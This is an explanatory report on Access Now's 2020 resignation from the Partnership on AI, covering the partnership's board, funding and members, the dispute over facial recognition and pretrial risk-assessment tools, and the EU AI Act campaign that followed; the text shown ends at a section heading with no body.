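# Access Now's 2020 resignation from the Partnership on AI and the dispute over industry-funded AI ethics

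## What the Partnership on AI is and why Access Now joined it

On 13 October 2020, the international digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI). Large technology companies had founded PAI, a US nonprofit, four years earlier to develop good practice for artificial intelligence. In a letter to PAI's leadership, Access Now wrote that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking and that it had not found that PAI changed its member companies' attitude.

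Civil society here means organisations outside government and business that speak for public or group interests, such as human-rights groups. Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* (2019) says that Access Now gives technical support to internet users at risk, campaigns on policy, makes grants to grassroots groups and runs gatherings such as RightsCon. Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy, gives examples of the AI work Access Now submitted to public authorities: comments on a draft recommendation about algorithmic systems from the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body; a submission on the Australian government's AI ethics framework; and comments on ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the European Commission. Unlike PAI, those authorities can make rules or advise the people who do.

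### Founders and aims

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 28 September 2016. Writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) described a forum for open discussion that would advance public understanding and formulate best practices on the field's hardest ethical issues. He also wrote of the need for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". In the press release, carried in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies promised to invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board.

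The companies planned for members to do research together and publish it under an open licence. The Computing Research Association's *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI* (2016) quoted a passage that listed fairness, transparency, privacy and the reliability of the technology among the subjects. PAI also posted eight tenets of responsible development. McGill University's list includes protecting people's privacy and security, and working on AI that people can understand.

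PAI later set out four goals in its *About Us*: to develop and share best practices, advance public understanding, provide an open platform for discussion, and support socially beneficial uses of AI. It said it was not a lobbying organisation, though it meant to be a resource for policymakers.

All four goals depend on persuasion. PAI issues voluntary guidance, which companies may adopt or ignore without penalty. Its 2020 annual report listed, among other work, twelve principles for labelling manipulated media online, a project on documenting machine-learning systems, and a public database of more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. PAI did sometimes take a firm position. In April 2020 it opposed using PATTERN, an algorithm that predicts rearrest, to decide which US federal prisoners should move to home confinement during the pandemic. That criticism was directed at the Justice Department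 rather than a PAI member company.

PAI says it became a multistakeholder body in 2017, when nonprofit directors joined its board. In a multistakeholder body, companies, civil society, academics and sometimes governments develop rules or guidance together. Critics often accuse such bodies of ethics washing, in which companies use talk of ethics, or membership of ethics bodies, to look responsible and avoid binding rules.

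### The board

MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reproduced PAI's January 2017 statement, which named twelve directors, six from companies and six whom PAI called independent.

| Company directors | Independent directors |
|---|---|
| Greg Corrado, Google/DeepMind | Dario Amodei, OpenAI |
| Tom Gruber, Apple | Jason Furman, Peterson Institute of International Economics |
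| Ralf Herbrich, Amazon | Subbarao Kambhampati, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and Arizona State University |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Deirdre Mulligan, University of California, Berkeley |
| Yann LeCun, Facebook | Carol Rose, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| Francesca Rossi, IBM | Eric Sears, MacArthur Foundation |

Apple had just become a formal member. According to SiliconANGLE, Apple had worked with the group since the start and received the right to appoint a director in exchange for its backing. PAI now counts Apple among its founding companies.

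PAI's bylaws require its board to have equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The board approves every membership application and the overall research and strategic framework, but directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this is to stop them from dictating findings, including findings that run against the founding companies' profit interests.

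That protects existing projects but does less for ones nobody has started, because the board decides strategy, including the choice of subjects. If the twelve directors split into two blocs of six, neither the companies nor the nonprofits could pass a strategy alone. A group that wanted PAI to confront its corporate members would therefore have needed more than a tie.

"Not-for-profit" is also a much wider category than civil society. Of the six independent directors in 2017, only Rose came from a campaigning rights group. Amodei worked for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit but had backers including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). Two of PAI's founding companies therefore supported an organisation with an independent seat. PAI's 2020 report listed OpenAI under industry.

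The mix of directors had changed only slightly around the time of the resignation. Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, a roster from about 2021, still lists Rose, along with Angela Glover Blackwell of PolicyLink, an American group that works on racial and economic equity. The other directors from outside the companies were two academics, PAI's acting head, and Sears of the MacArthur Foundation. An older version of PAI's governance page lists MacArthur among its philanthropic funders. Both the company directors and the outside directors therefore included people from PAI's funders, though a foundation has no AI products to defend.

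### The money

PAI says its income comes from membership dues paid by its for-profit Partners (its word for member organisations), plus contributions and grants from foundations. It does not mention dues from nonprofits, so joining is cheap for a small advocacy group, and PAI's budget does not depend on such groups staying.

PAI classes its primary corporate funding as "non-earmarked", meaning that donors do not tie it to a particular purpose, such as one study or programme. PAI takes the money as general operating support, which it can spend on any of its work, and treats the payments as charitable gifts with no goods or services in return. PAI says this is meant to keep corporate funders from having undue influence over its agenda or particular programmes. The rule prevents one form of pressure, since a company that sells a surveillance product cannot shape PAI's work on surveillance by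 paying for it specifically, or stop funding that work while continuing to fund the rest.

A company that dislikes PAI's general direction can still leave, because for-profit Partners contribute yearly and can choose not to renew. Nobody has to threaten to leave for staff to understand this. Paying members do leave. The accounting firm EY joined in September 2019, according to Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019), but is missing from the list of Partners in the 2020 annual report. Its absence is not evidence of a quarrel, since companies drop memberships for many reasons, including cost.

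How much a departure would hurt depends on how much money is involved. PAI's total revenue was $7,720,140 in 2020, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), and $9,023,889 in 2024, according to a later return (2026). In its annual report for 2025, PAI said that 53% of its revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic. If the same split had held in 2024, the corporate part would have been about $4.8 million, which is trivial for Microsoft or Google but more than half of PAI's revenue.

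Philanthropic funding makes PAI less dependent on companies, and PAI could probably survive the loss of any single company unless that company gave far more than the others. Still, a company that leaves takes its contribution with it, whereas when Access Now left, PAI lost a critic's participation and perhaps some credibility, but no dues. The funding split does not show how much each company gives or prove that any has used its money as leverage.

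### Who the Partners are

PAI began as a handful of companies and soon became, by headcount, mostly something else. In May 2017 it added 22 organisations, 14 of them nonprofits, as Associations Now's *Partnership on AI Welcomes New Members, Including 14 Nonprofits* (2017) reported, and in September 2019 it announced that it had reached 100 Partners. The annual report for 2020, which came out in February 2021 and no longer lists Access Now, gives 98:

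| Type of Partner | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 52 | 53% |
| Academic | 26 | 27% |
| Industry | 17 | 17% |
| Media | 3 | 3% |

On these figures, companies were outnumbered by more than four to one, but there are several reasons not to conclude that they had less influence.

One is the make-up of the 52. They include well-known rights groups such as the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Article 19 and WITNESS, but also Software.org, the foundation of the software industry's trade group, BSA. Business for Social Responsibility offers consulting and works with a network of more than 250 member companies. Underwriters Laboratories has a nonprofit parent and commercial businesses that test and certify products. When Samasource joined, it said that it supplied training data to a quarter of the Fortune 50, the largest American companies by revenue, and that its mission was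 to lift low-income people out of poverty through digital work. UNICEF and the United Nations Development Programme, which are intergovernmental bodies, are also counted among the 52. Some of these organisations may be willing to criticise technology companies, but the figure reflects tax status or something close to it, not how many groups would press companies on human rights.

Partners do not vote on what PAI does, which makes their numbers less important. According to PAI, they "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate", while the board approves strategy and the staff produce the work. A fifty-third nonprofit would have taken part in discussions but would not have added a vote on the board.

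Even if a rights group gets its wording into a working group's final text, the text will change nothing until a company builds it into a product or a policy, and the 17 industry Partners had the products to change. They could also spare paid staff for meetings more easily than a small charity could. PAI recognised this difficulty in its goals, where it undertook to ensure that key stakeholders had the resources to take part fully.

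Finally, outsiders had little means of checking who influenced PAI's recommendations. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* pointed out that PAI publishes its members' names but rarely discloses which of them contributed to a given policy paper. Without that information, outsiders cannot trace a recommendation to the group that asked for it or identify recommendations that companies persuaded PAI to leave out. Critics therefore cannot easily show that companies got their way.

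### What Access Now wanted in 2019

The Partnership on AI announced nine new Partners on 15 May 2019, including Access Now, Business for Social Responsibility and Underwriters Laboratories. Access Now was therefore a member for almost 17 months, longer than the "about a year" VentureBeat reported.

In its announcement, Access Now sounded hopeful about joining. It looked forward to working with others on evidence-based policies, best practices and ways "to create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for risks and harms to human rights. It planned to contribute research on how AI systems affect those rights, develop recommendations for organisations' everyday work, and speak up for the groups most at risk. But it considered a balanced mix of business and civil society representatives essential, and expected that civil society's involvement could make the outcome "more grounded and impartial".

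WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, also saw an opening in PAI and joined. In *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI*, Gregory wrote of a critical opportunity to have AI used in ways that protect and enhance rights. He hoped to work on facial recognition and deepfakes there, among other subjects.

Access Now's reservation was about ethics as a policy tool. It accepted that principles such as fairness and respect for human autonomy belonged at the forefront of any guidelines, but called them only a first step. Ethics was "not sufficient", it wrote, and had to go together with enforcement of existing law and the development of new, binding safeguards. Fanny Hidvegi, a member of Access Now's staff, sat on the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI and had contributed to its ethics guidelines. Access Now presented PAI as a chance to continue that work on a broader scale.

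So Access Now already preferred binding rules when it joined, and did not think good practice alone would be enough. It is harder to explain why it expected enforcement from PAI. Suleyman had used the word "accountability" at the launch, but PAI's four goals give it no power to inspect or penalise companies. Access Now most likely hoped to use PAI to build support among companies for rules that somebody else would enforce.

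By the time it resigned, Access Now was asking in particular for human rights impact assessments and a red line against facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. A human rights impact assessment is a check, usually before deployment, of how a system could affect people's legally recognised rights. A company can carry one out voluntarily and still sell the system afterwards, so PAI could in principle have recommended the practice to all its members. A red line is a ban on a use of technology, whatever safeguards accompany it. Agreement on the one Access Now wanted, by contrast, would have required some of PAI's corporate Partners to endorse a ban on part of their own business.

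## The resignation letter and PAI's reply

Access Now kept its resignation letter polite, writing that it had not taken the decision lightly and had learned from its conversations with other members. It gave three reasons for leaving:

- Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" to play within PAI.
- PAI had not changed the attitude of its member companies, or encouraged them to respond to civil society or consult it "on a systematic basis".
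- Members' views differed so radically that PAI's outputs had not been useful for Access Now's priorities.

In its complaints about civil society's role and the companies' attitude, Access Now alleged that PAI had failed. PAI could rebut these complaints by showing that rights groups had as much influence as before or that companies had begun to behave differently. The complaint about outputs is that Access Now and PAI had incompatible aims, which could be true even if PAI was doing its job well. Access Now seems to have accepted this. It wrote that PAI's outputs "cannot match or be brought in line with" its own positions, and that it wanted to put its effort where it would have the most impact, at a time when more governments were open to banning facial recognition.

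Access Now gave no examples of PAI excluding civil society from a decision, companies weakening a recommendation, or a company refusing to consult. It may have wanted to be discreet about private discussions, but the omission makes the charge of a shrinking role especially hard to check, because testing it would require comparing what rights groups did in PAI in 2019 and in 2020. The phrase "on a systematic basis" also leaves open the possibility that companies occasionally consulted civil society.

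The letter came four days after PAI's annual members' meeting, held online from 7 to 9 October. Partnership on AI's *From Insight to Impact* (2020), a post about the meeting, was published the day after the letter but does not mention the resignation. Its list of the topics members heard about includes manipulated media, the publication of risky research, algorithmic fairness, criminal justice and the sharing of AI's economic benefits, but not facial recognition.

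### The facial recognition dispute

PAI had earlier held workshops on facial recognition with Partners and outside experts, between September 2019 and January 2020, and on 19 February 2020 it published an explainer, *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*. According to Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), the aim was to give policymakers, journalists and the public a shared vocabulary. The explainer distinguishes detection (finding a face in an image), verification (checking that a face belongs to a particular person, as when someone unlocks a phone) and identification (working out who an unknown person is). It also lists questions policymakers can ask about a system. Its definition of facial recognition excludes software that only categorises facial characteristics, because such software does not identify anyone.

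In a statement for PAI's announcement, Access Now called the explainer "an important contribution to the debate" and asked for red lines in areas where nobody should develop or deploy the technology. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International wrote that PAI's meetings had been "critical in furthering Amnesty's analysis".

Eight months before it resigned, Access Now publicly praised a piece of PAI's work on the subject over which it later left. The praise is consistent with the letter, because clear definitions can improve a debate without helping one side win it, and organisations tend to be generous in each other's press releases. But it suggests that PAI gave rights groups something of value, and that they met the people who build these systems in at least one project.

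PAI took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. VentureBeat pointed out that PAI's members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors, as well as the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had led or supported bans in American cities, state legislatures and Congress. Any position would have put PAI at odds with some of its members.

A disagreement about method lay behind the dispute. Access Now wrote that it supported human rights impact assessments and red lines "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". The table applies each approach to police use of live facial recognition in a public square.

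| Approach | What it involves | Possible result in the public square |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Companies commit to principles such as fairness, usually without penalties | The vendor promises to build and sell the system responsibly |
| Risk-based | Lawmakers sort uses of AI by how much harm they could do, with stricter duties for the riskier ones | Police may use the system if they and the vendor meet those duties |
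| Sandboxing | Developers try out a system under a regulator's supervision | Police and the vendor run a supervised trial |
| Human rights impact assessment | Someone examines the effects on people's rights, usually before deployment | Police go ahead only if the assessment supports it, provided the law makes its result binding |
| Red line | Lawmakers prohibit the use | Police may not use the system |

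These approaches can overlap. A risk-based law may ban the uses in its top tier, and an impact assessment has to consider risks. Access Now's objection was largely about the burden of proof. It advised the EU to place that burden on the organisation behind a system, for all applications in all domains, and to make impact assessments mandatory. Under a risk-based law, a system that lawmakers have put in a low tier largely escapes that examination, even if they have misjudged it. Daniel Leufer, an Access Now policy analyst, later made a similar argument in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, comparing the EU's AI law unfavourably with its data protection law, which starts from people's rights.

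The case for sorting by risk is mostly practical. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, says most AI systems pose limited or no risk. If that is right, a full assessment of every spam filter would take time that regulators could spend on police surveillance. But this argument does not apply to facial recognition in public places, which almost any sensible ranking of risks would put near the top.

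### Lyons's reply

Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, answered the letter in comments to VentureBeat. In response to the charge that companies had not changed, she said that PAI worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour and that she hoped this work would produce results over the next year. She said that changing industry practice took a long time and that PAI was a young organisation with only two years of programme work. She saw early evidence of results in "some of the incremental choices that our corporate members have made".

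Access Now had been a member for almost 17 months of those two years, so it had seen most of the work Lyons was describing. Lyons also conceded part of the complaint, predicting that PAI would need more time "to really meaningfully move the needle". The two sides' accounts of the facts were fairly close, since Access Now saw no change in the companies' attitude and Lyons saw small changes, though she expected larger ones.

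Lyons gave two kinds of example. One was that Facebook, Microsoft and other companies had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest, overseen by PAI, to build tools that spot manipulated video. Joining a contest commits a company to much less than changing how it builds or sells a product. The other was PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency, which Lyons thought had "really influenced" how companies handled such problems internally. That influence would be better evidence against Access Now's complaint, but Lyons declined to name companies or organisations that had taken part. She may have owed them confidentiality, but outsiders could check neither her claim nor Access Now's.

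Amazon and Microsoft made a more visible change in June 2020, during mass protests, when they announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to American police. Lyons did not cite these among the examples VentureBeat reported. The moratoriums weaken the argument that industry can only move slowly, although a temporary halt to sales is easier to announce than a lasting change in how a company develops its products.

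According to VentureBeat, Lyons did not directly answer the charge that civil society's role was shrinking. She said that consensus among diverse voices was hard to reach and could not be rushed, and that PAI was equipping its members to talk directly to one another about difficult issues. Her reply described access to a conversation, while Access Now had complained about how much civil society could achieve in it.

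Lyons said PAI decided case by case whether to take a position, depending on where it could have the most impact, and was not always in the best position to take one. PAI had previously called for special visas for AI researchers and opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial detention decisions, so it had no general rule of neutrality that would have kept it from opposing facial recognition.

Visas for researchers would help PAI's corporate members, whereas a ban on facial recognition would have cost some of them sales. Lyons also said that PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies, although it did have an initiative on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely. These cases fit the suspicion that PAI avoided subjects that threatened its funders, but they fit Lyons's explanation about as well, because a body that works by consensus has least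 to offer on subjects where its members disagree most. Either way, PAI would not support the ban that Access Now wanted.

### Changes at PAI after the resignation

PAI announced on 16 December 2020 that Lyons would leave at the end of January. In her part of *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020), Lyons said she was leaving after three years "to pursue a new opportunity and to take time for personal commitments". Lyons and Horvitz did not mention Access Now, which had resigned nine weeks earlier, and the timing is not evidence of a connection. Rebecca Finlay, a PAI director and vice-president of the Canadian research institute CIFAR, became acting executive director.

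Some other rights groups also disappeared from PAI's membership. The table compares the members VentureBeat named in October 2020 with the lists PAI published in February 2021 and in its annual report for 2025.

| Organisation | VentureBeat, October 2020 | PAI list, February 2021 | PAI list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Member | Absent | Absent |
| Human Rights Watch | Member | Absent | Absent |
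| EFF | Member | Listed | Absent |
| ACLU | Member | Listed | Listed |
| Article 19 | Not mentioned | Listed | Listed |
| AI Now | Not mentioned | Listed | Listed |

PAI gives no reasons for the absences in either report. Human Rights Watch and EFF had both joined in May 2017, so neither was a new member. A group can drop off a list because it objects to something, has other priorities, or did not renew its membership. VentureBeat may also have relied on an old list, in which case Amnesty and Human Rights Watch could have left before Access Now did. The lists therefore do not show that other groups left in protest after Access Now did.

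The ACLU campaigned for bans on facial recognition and remained a Partner. AI Now, an American research institute, and Data Privacy Brazil both signed Access Now's 2021 call for a worldwide ban, and both are on PAI's list for 2025. These groups evidently did not think that supporting a ban required them to leave. PAI has also continued to recruit, announcing six new Partners in September 2026 and eight more in October.

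### Access Now's campaign for bans

After leaving, Access Now concentrated on persuading lawmakers. On 7 June 2021 it and more than 175 organisations, activists and researchers called in a letter for legal prohibitions on facial recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance, according to Access Now's *Civil society ban biometric surveillance*. The prohibitions would cover both governments and private companies. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and three other groups helped draft the letter, which appears in Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. The signatories wrote that "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat". Even good guidance on using the technology responsibly has little value to anyone who believes that.

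The main opportunity was in Brussels, where the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Access Now had set out its case two months earlier in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, but the Commission chose a risk-based law. In its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Access Now still welcomed the proposal as "a workable framework" that needed significant changes. It was more willing to compromise over a binding law than it had been over PAI's voluntary guidance.

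Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of rights groups, then led the drafting of an amendment on remote biometric identification, which uses faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. According to Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal*, the amendment would have banned the practice in publicly accessible spaces for everyone and without exceptions, whether live or on recorded footage. The European Parliament came close to this in June 2023. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* welcomed a text that fully banned live identification in public and banned most identification from recordings, but criticised the lack of prohibitions protecting migrants.

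The final law, which Parliament adopted in March 2024, was weaker. Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short* reported that its ban covers only live identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and that police may still use the technology there to search for trafficking victims, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in certain violent crimes. Article 19's *EU: AI Act passed in Parliament fails to ban harmful biometric technologies* called the exceptions wide and objected that the ban did not cover recorded footage. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) called the law a failure for human rights and blamed lobbying by industry and law enforcement. Companies could therefore press their interests in a legislature too, although its decisions were binding.

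Some campaigners were less negative. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi had complained that the law took steps to legalise live facial recognition across the EU. But Jakubowska's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* also described the law as a precedent, because lawmakers had accepted, despite industry opposition, that some uses of AI should be illegal. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, Hidvegi said that the earlier proposal's risk-based approach fell short of expectations but included "very important safeguards".

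The EU's AI Act partly matches the 2020 letter. It includes red lines and impact assessments, but within a risk-based structure, and it also provides for sandboxes. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists August 2027 as the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox running.

Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including bans on social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added it through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that Parliament approved in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final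 approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

The same package delayed much of the rest of the law. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Remote biometric identification counts as high-risk where the law does not ban it, so many of the systems Access Now wanted to prohibit do not yet have to meet even the high-risk requirements.

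Access Now, Amnesty, Article 19 and other groups asked Parliament to reject the amendments. In their joint position, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they welcomed the fact that fundamental rights impact assessments had survived industry pressure to remove or replace them. These assessments are the law's version of what Access Now had asked for in 2020. The groups worried that organisations would use the data protection paperwork they already produce instead. They also objected that police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, and that European companies may export systems they cannot legally sell at home.

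Access Now did not need to leave PAI to run this campaign. Hidvegi had worked on EU policy while Access Now was a member, and Article 19 pursued similar aims without leaving. At most, the resignation freed staff time and kept Access Now from lending its name to guidance it considered inadequate.

Access Now has also put pressure on companies from outside. In its *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, it joined a call for them to stop supplying AI for military targeting. *Shadowy surveillance*, by Wajd and Rodelli, presented Access Now's research on the firms that build the EU's border surveillance.

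Access Now still took part in forums that include industry. In February 2025 it attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, which the French government convened. In *AI Action Summit*, it made a familiar complaint, writing that the organisers had invited only a few civil society groups and seemed to have given priority to speakers from technology companies. It wrote that civil society's role in the global governance of AI remained "ad-hoc and limited".

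## The argument that industry-funded bodies legitimise companies

Access Now's letter complained that civil society had little influence in PAI, but did not explain why. Critics of industry-funded AI ethics already had an explanation, which runs in five steps:

1. Companies pay for a forum on the ethics of their technology.
2. Respected nonprofits and universities join it.
3. The forum looks for consensus, so demands that threaten profits drop out.
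4. The nonprofits' names lend credibility to the recommendations that remain.
5. Lawmakers feel less pressure to act, because somebody seems to be dealing with the problem.

An industry-funded body could legitimise companies without anyone planning it. Companies funded PAI and respected nonprofits joined it, but critics still have to show that consensus removed burdensome demands, that the nonprofits' names helped companies, and that lawmakers did less as a result. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, notes that companies tend to adopt words such as "safety" and "trust" while avoiding more political language about justice.

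Rodrigo Ochigame made one of the best-known versions of the argument in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI Partner. The article distinguished three ways the law can treat a technology. The table applies them to facial recognition, Ochigame's example, and to algorithms that help courts decide whom to jail before trial.

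| Regulation | What it means | Facial recognition | Pretrial algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Companies follow voluntary principles | Vendors promise fairness | Courts use any tool they like |
| Moderate | The law requires technical adjustments that do little harm to profits | Vendors must test for bias, as Microsoft proposed in Washington state | Courts must check their tools for bias |
| Restrictive | The law limits or bans use | A city bans the technology, as San Francisco did in 2019 | Courts may not use scores to detain people |

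Ochigame argued that technology companies tend to support either no regulation or moderate regulation, and to oppose restrictive regulation. Some large companies may prefer moderate rules to none, because they can pay for compliance teams more easily than smaller companies can. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it accepts limits on what it sells. If this argument is right, a body that depends on companies will recommend adjustments to their profitable products, but will not recommend that people stop using them.

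The claim that industry-funded bodies weaken pressure for legislation has the least evidence. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville all banned facial recognition in 2019, while PAI was operating, and the EU later passed its AI Act. Nobody can observe whether campaigners would have achieved more without PAI.

### The 2018 dispute over pretrial algorithms

California passed Senate Bill 10 in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Courts would use statistical tools to score how likely people were to miss a hearing or commit another crime before trial. The state's Judicial Council was writing rules for the tools, and in November PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

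Research at the Media Lab had led Ochigame and several colleagues to oppose these tools altogether. The tools typically learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. The researchers did not think technical adjustments could make them fair.

In December, Ochigame and three colleagues objected to PAI's draft. One wrote to Joichi Ito, the lab's director, and others that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by treating the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. A second called the draft weak and warned of "legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". A third wrote that the membership of the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits served "a legitimating function", and that none of them had "any power in PAI".

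That last claim was too strong, since the ACLU's Carol Rose sat on PAI's board. But Ito shared some of the researchers' concern. When David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, suggested that search and social media companies regulate themselves, Ito replied that civil society was not well represented in industry groups. He wrote that when the lab tried to prevent the use of algorithms that did not seem to work well, such as pretrial risk scores, PAI would "water down stuff we try to say".

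Ito's email is probably the best evidence in the dispute, because he was writing privately about an organisation his own lab belonged to and had little obvious reason to disparage it. But he did not say which words PAI had removed or who had wanted them removed.

Ochigame urged the lab to "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance". A colleague suggested giving the money the lab spent on supporting PAI to groups doing more substantial work on criminal justice. They believed that Ito could take this step because of the fund MIT shared with Harvard. The two universities' initiative had raised $26 million by 2017, according to an evaluation published by the Knight Foundation (2022). Its donors included Luminate, set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group, and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who also sat on Microsoft's board. Money from technology investors evidently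 did not stop the researchers from criticising PAI, at least in private.

The Media Lab stayed in PAI. In January 2019 the researchers joined a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair. According to Ochigame, the two men discussed how promoting AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though they said they had begun with nobler intentions. Ito had written before the meeting that Suleyman meant PAI to be more substantive, and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

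Ochigame, a critic of PAI, took part in this dispute and chose which emails to quote. The emails are good evidence of what people at one member organisation thought in private, but none of them shows a company asking PAI to soften the draft.

### PAI's April 2019 report

PAI published its findings on 26 April 2019, in Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. Some 30 to 40 Partners had suggested or written parts of it, but PAI warned against reading it as the view of any one of them. It set ten minimum requirements for using the tools:

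| Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and bias | Use data that measure what the tool is meant to predict; measure and reduce bias; give separate scores for separate risks |
| People who use the tools | Make predictions easy to interpret; show how uncertain they are; train judges and other users |
| Accountability | Reflect public policy goals; open designs and data to review; keep records so that defendants can challenge a score; audit the tools after courts adopt them |

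The demand about data is the hardest to meet. A tool meant to predict crime is usually trained on arrest records, and American police arrest Black people for marijuana possession much more often than white people, although the two groups use marijuana at similar rates. PAI knew of no tool whose makers had properly corrected for such problems. It also cited a study of one tool in which only 35% of the defendants at the highest of five risk levels missed court or were rearrested. A judge might easily assume that at least 80% would.

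The Partnership on AI concluded that no existing risk assessment tool would fully meet properly set standards. In its 2019 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards*, it recommended that policymakers "either avoid using risk assessments altogether for decisions to incarcerate" or resolve the problems through future standards. It thought using the tools to release more people automatically might be reasonable.

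Ochigame quotes colleagues' descriptions of the draft rather than its text, so it is difficult to tell how far the final statement moved from it. Ochigame does say that PAI's staff responded to criticism by noting in the final statement that many experts thought courts could never justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession", but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nonprofits had no power at all.

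The press release contains almost the same sentence and a list of topics that Ochigame also quotes. If this was the final statement Ochigame meant, the article left out the statement's strongest parts. PAI had presented avoiding the tools as one of two acceptable options, and had written that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted thought the tools were not ready for use in decisions to incarcerate people.

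In the report, PAI addressed much of the Media Lab researchers' criticism. They had accused it of treating a moral question as a technical one. PAI asked whether courts should decide one person's liberty from data about other people, and advised legislators to compare the tools with other reforms as well as with existing courts. But it left open the possibility of improving the tools, which the researchers had rejected. PAI's members could not agree on whether a better tool could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing.

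Rights groups outside the Media Lab also differed in what they asked of the Judicial Council. Human Rights Watch (2018) reminded the council that it had opposed the law, partly because the law required profile-based risk assessment. EFF asked for "meaningful restrictions" on the tools. In Koepke's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, a coalition that included AI Now and the civil-rights technology group Upturn argued that the proposed rules needed significant modifications. The law already mandated the tools, so asking for changes to the rules did not mean these groups approved of the tools.

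Logan Koepke of Upturn later endorsed the report in PAI's press release, saying that to Upturn's knowledge no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the ten requirements. He also pointed out that civil rights groups had already raised many important criticisms. PAI had joined their side fairly late, but it brought the support of AI researchers.

### Whether the stand cost companies anything

Ochigame questioned whether PAI's concession showed independence. It was "easier to make", Ochigame wrote, because none of the major companies in PAI sold risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, which were too controversial and had too small a market. By contrast, facial recognition had a much larger market, in which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated.

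PAI's later refusal to take a position on facial recognition fits this pattern, but the two cases cannot establish it because they differ in other ways. California was about to require pretrial tools by law, which gave PAI a specific decision to influence. PAI's members also largely agreed that the existing tools were not ready, but were deeply divided over banning facial recognition.

PAI researcher Alice Xiang gave VentureBeat a different reason for the choice of subject, saying that PAI had consciously started with criminal justice because questions of bias mattered most where people's liberty was at stake. That is a good reason to study pretrial algorithms, but it would also have been a reason to oppose some police uses of facial recognition. PAI's 2020 criticism of the prison algorithm PATTERN adds little evidence because it concerned the same kind of tool. It would be stronger evidence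 if PAI told customers to stop using a product that earned its major funders a lot of money.

Ochigame's rejoinder also complicates the original complaint. If the companies had no pretrial tools to sell, they had no such sales to protect by weakening the draft in 2018. They might still have wanted to promote the general idea that better engineering can fix biased algorithms, which would help them sell other products. But PAI's staff and academic members could also have preferred technical solutions because of their own technical backgrounds, without pressure from companies.

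A recommendation can help defendants even if it has little effect on companies, but it is then weaker evidence that PAI is willing to confront its funders.

### How scholars used the resignation

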